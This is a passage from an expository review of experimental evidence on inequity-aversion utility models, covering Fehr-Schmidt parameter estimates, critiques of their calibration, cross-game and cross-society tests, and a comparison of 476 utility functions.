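| Individual choices, such as dictator games | 0.12 | 0.31 |

These are simple averages. The first α implies a rejection threshold of 28% and the second implies one of 10%. Nunnari and Pozzi think that α in strategic games also captures reciprocity, which would fit the evidence that responders react to a proposer's intentions. For β, they suggest that people feel worse about being ahead when they alone determined the result. A preference for efficiency could contribute to both differences, because it lowers the apparent α and raises the apparent β. Many of the individual tasks involved a trade-off between equality and efficiency.

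The estimates only weakly support Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α is at least as large as β. In 83 of the 140 cases with estimates of both, α was no larger than β. Publication bias probably does not explain the positive means of α and β. Nunnari and Pozzi found a suspicious jump in the number of estimates at the threshold for statistical significance, but after they corrected for bias, the mean α was still 0.34 and the mean β was still 0.40.

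### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose their numbers to fit?

Fehr and Schmidt based their distribution of α and β on ultimatum games and then applied it to other games. In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that the ultimatum data left a lot of freedom in choosing the distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt had used this freedom to fit the results they wanted to explain.

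The middle group is given a β of 0.25, but ultimatum offers only suggest that its β lies between about 0.235 and 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma that Blanco and colleagues used, two players who cooperate get £14 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets £17 and leaves the other with £7. Someone whose partner has already cooperated should also cooperate if 14 is more than 17 − 10β, which means a β above 0.3. With a β of 0.25, the middle group defects, and the model predicts that 40% of people return cooperation. A β of 0.35 fits the ultimatum offers just as well, but the model then predicts 70%. In the experiment, 38% returned cooperation.

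Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that people with a high α tend to have a high β. According to Blanco and colleagues, they did so to account for the results of other experiments. The data from Royal Holloway show no such correlation, but Bellemare and colleagues found a positive one in their Dutch sample, so the assumption may be correct. However, the ultimatum data in the 1999 paper could not have established it.

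Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in *On Inequity Aversion: A Reply to Binmore and Shaked* (2010). They defended their numbers as a rough calibration, meant to show that one plausible distribution is consistent with behaviour in many games, and stressed that several of their main results do not depend on exact values. This is a good defence of their prediction for competing proposers, which holds for every allowed α and β. The defence is weaker for predictions that depend on how many people have a β above some cutoff, because the choice of numbers can then decide whether the model succeeds.

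### The same people in four games

A better test is to measure α and β in some games and use them to predict behavior in others. Blanco and colleagues had 72 people play four games without learning any results until the end, and dropped 11 whose answers did not give a clear α or β. Among the remaining 61, the distribution of α was close to Fehr and Schmidt's. The distribution of β differed significantly, with 56% of people at 0.5 or above, compared with the 40% Fehr and Schmidt assumed.

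The experiment included a public good game as well as the ultimatum game, the modified dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. Each player had £10 and could contribute any part of it to a common pot, and every pound contributed paid each of the two players 70p. Contributing a pound therefore costs the giver 30p and reduces their lead by £1. Someone with a β below 0.3 should never contribute, while someone with a higher β may match what they expect the other player to give.

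The next table compares the number of people predicted to make each choice with the number who did. The last two columns show whether they were the same people.

| Choice | Predicted | Actual | Made by those predicted to | Made by the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
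| Cooperate as first player | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Return the first player's cooperation | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |

In the first three rows, the predicted totals are close enough to the actual ones that the differences could be due to chance, but the model predicts individual choices little better than guessing. For example, a third of those predicted to cooperate as first player did so, and so did about a third of those predicted not to. In the last row, the predicted total is badly wrong, but people with a high β were more likely to return cooperation.

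Even where the predicted totals are good, they depend on convenient assumptions about beliefs. The first two predictions are only minimums, because a proposer with a low β may also offer half out of fear of rejection. If proposers had known how responders would behave, they should all have offered half. If everyone had known the true distribution of α and β, nobody should have contributed to the public good, yet 44 people did.

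People's choices were still related across games. Those who returned cooperation also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game, contribute more to the public good and cooperate as first player. Nine people were cooperative in all four decisions and eleven in none. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some people follow a rule of cooperating and expecting others to do the same. Such a person would cooperate as first player and reject low offers. Under inequity aversion, however, people who cooperate as first player should have a low α and so accept low offers.

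Their general explanation is that inequity aversion stands in for different motives in different games. Rejections may come from anger, gifts from a liking for equality, and contributions from an expectation that others will contribute. Each game may then produce the proportions of generous and selfish choices that the model predicts, even though the people who make each kind of choice change from game to game. This may be good enough for predicting how a large group will behave, but it is a serious failure in a theory of what individuals want.

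### Predicting other people's gifts

Bellemare and colleagues used preferences estimated from their Dutch sample's ultimatum choices to predict what 260 other members of the same panel would give as dictators. The possible gifts included 4.50 and 5.50 out of 10 euros but not an equal split. The model correctly predicted that 4.50 would be the most common gift, but underestimated how common it would be. Its predictions were otherwise quite close to the actual distribution.

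This success depended on using proposers' own beliefs about which offers would be accepted. When Bellemare and colleagues used the true acceptance rates instead, the model predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and almost none would give 4.50. A researcher who gets proposers' beliefs wrong will attribute the effects of those beliefs to α and β.

About 43% of the Dutch responders rejected very high offers as well as very low ones, and only a little over 55% would have accepted the entire 10 euros. Rejecting the full amount requires a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions exclude. Responders risked little money by answering this way, because proposers rarely make such offers. Young, highly educated people, who also minded being ahead the least, gave these answers much less often, so student samples may underestimate how much the general population dislikes inequality.

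### One parameter in 15 societies

Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, asked whether a single number could explain the differences between 15 societies, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, city workers in Ghana and students in the United States. In most of these societies, about 30 people played each role, for stakes of roughly a day's wage. The average dictator gift ranged from 26% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to 47% in rural Missouri and among the Sanquianga of Colombia.

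The utility function is a player's own payoff minus a multiple of the variance of everyone's payoffs:

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − (ψ/*n*) × sum of (*x*ⱼ − mean payoff)² over all players.

Barr and colleagues call the parameter α, but it is written ψ here because it penalises being ahead and being behind equally. With two players and a pie of 1, the function equals the ERC example function with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2ψ. A dictator gives 1/2 − 1/(2ψ), or nothing if ψ is below 1. At ψ = 2, a person gives 25% as a dictator and rejects ultimatum offers below 19%, so one value of ψ can produce realistic behaviour in both roles. Above ψ = 4, a responder also rejects very high offers. In the data, such rejections were concentrated in the societies with the most generous dictators, as the function predicts.

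The third game distinguishes this function from ERC. Two players divide a pie of 10 while a third player has 5, and the third player can pay 1 to have the first player fined 3. The third player has exactly a third of the total no matter how the first two divide the pie. A fine would cost money and almost always move this share away from a third, so an ERC player who cares about money would never pay for one. But in most of the societies, third players often fined first players who made low offers.

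If the first player keeps everything, a fine changes the payoffs from (10, 0, 5) to (7, 0, 4). The fine is worthwhile for the third player under the variance function if ψ is above 1.2 (with the pie normalised to 1), and under inequity aversion if α + β/2 is above 1. The Gini coefficient falls only from 0.44 to 0.42, because the fine shrinks the total as well as the gaps. With the subtracted Gini utility, the third player would therefore need a *k* of about 50 to pay for the fine.

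Barr and colleagues conclude that most of their predictions hold and that dislike of inequality is the main motive in these games. They attribute the failed predictions to uncertainty, a desire for revenge, and a few players who used the games to signal something about themselves.

Some of the averages seem to fit worse than this summary suggests. The Sanquianga's average gift of 47% corresponds to a ψ of about 17 and a rejection threshold of 35%, but their actual average threshold was 12%. Among the Gusii of Kenya, the average gift of 33% corresponds to a threshold of 22%, but the actual average was 38%. These comparisons are only rough, because a society's average may not describe any of its members. Still, the more generous society had the lower rejection threshold, and changing ψ can't reproduce that.

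### Distinct types of people

If averages mislead, one option is to estimate a few types. In a finite-mixture model, the researcher assumes a fixed number of types and estimates the parameters of each type together with its share of the population. Nunnari and Pozzi give one set of estimates from a 2019 study by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, which allowed for reciprocity separately:

| Share of people | α |
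|---|---|
| 40.5% | −0.16 |
| 47.4% | −0.07 |
| 12.1% | 0.44 |

About one person in eight minds being behind enough to reject offers below 23%, while the others are slightly pleased when a richer person gains. The average is about −0.04, which on its own would wrongly suggest that nobody minds being behind.

These three types do not match the three that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe found among students in Tilburg, 38% of whom disliked being behind but enjoyed being ahead. The two models include different motives besides inequality, and the participants played different games. The types are probably better understood as convenient summaries of one dataset than as natural kinds of people.

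### A comparison of 476 utility functions

Most studies compare only a few utility functions. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 476, which they built by switching 14 features on or off. In their main experiment, 73 undergraduates repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another student, or predicted what the other student would choose. Every payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5.

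They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a better fit and higher for each extra parameter. The best function had seven parameters: weights on the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that let these effects grow faster or slower than the payoffs. Including concern for the other player's payoff improved the score by 433 points on average, and using separate weights for being behind and being ahead improved it by 355. Versions in which people cared about the smallest or largest payoff did much worse.

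The average weight was 0.26 on being ahead and 0.02 on being behind. This supports Fehr and Schmidt's distinction between the two, but not their assumption that being behind weighs at least as much as being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for individual choices show the same pattern.

The estimates for individuals are less certain. The share of people who dislike the other person's gains is about 27% in the introduction but 51% in the results section. Students also met the same partners again, so some apparently spiteful choices may have been retaliation. They earned course credit instead of money.

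Using payoff ratios worsened the score more than any other feature, by 1,548 points on average. These ratios compared a player's payoff in one option with the same player's payoff in the other. If a student could have 4 points or 2, the ratio for the first option was 4/6, whatever the other student received. Comparisons between the two students always used differences, so this result isn't evidence against the kind of ratios used in ERC and the Gini coefficient.

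None of the 476 functions therefore included a player's share of the pie, so the ranking doesn't show whether people judge inequality by shares or by gaps. The same data could help to answer that question, because the random payoffs include choices such as 2 points for the chooser and 1 for the other player against 5 and 4. The gap is 1 point in both options, but the chooser's share falls from 67% to 56%.
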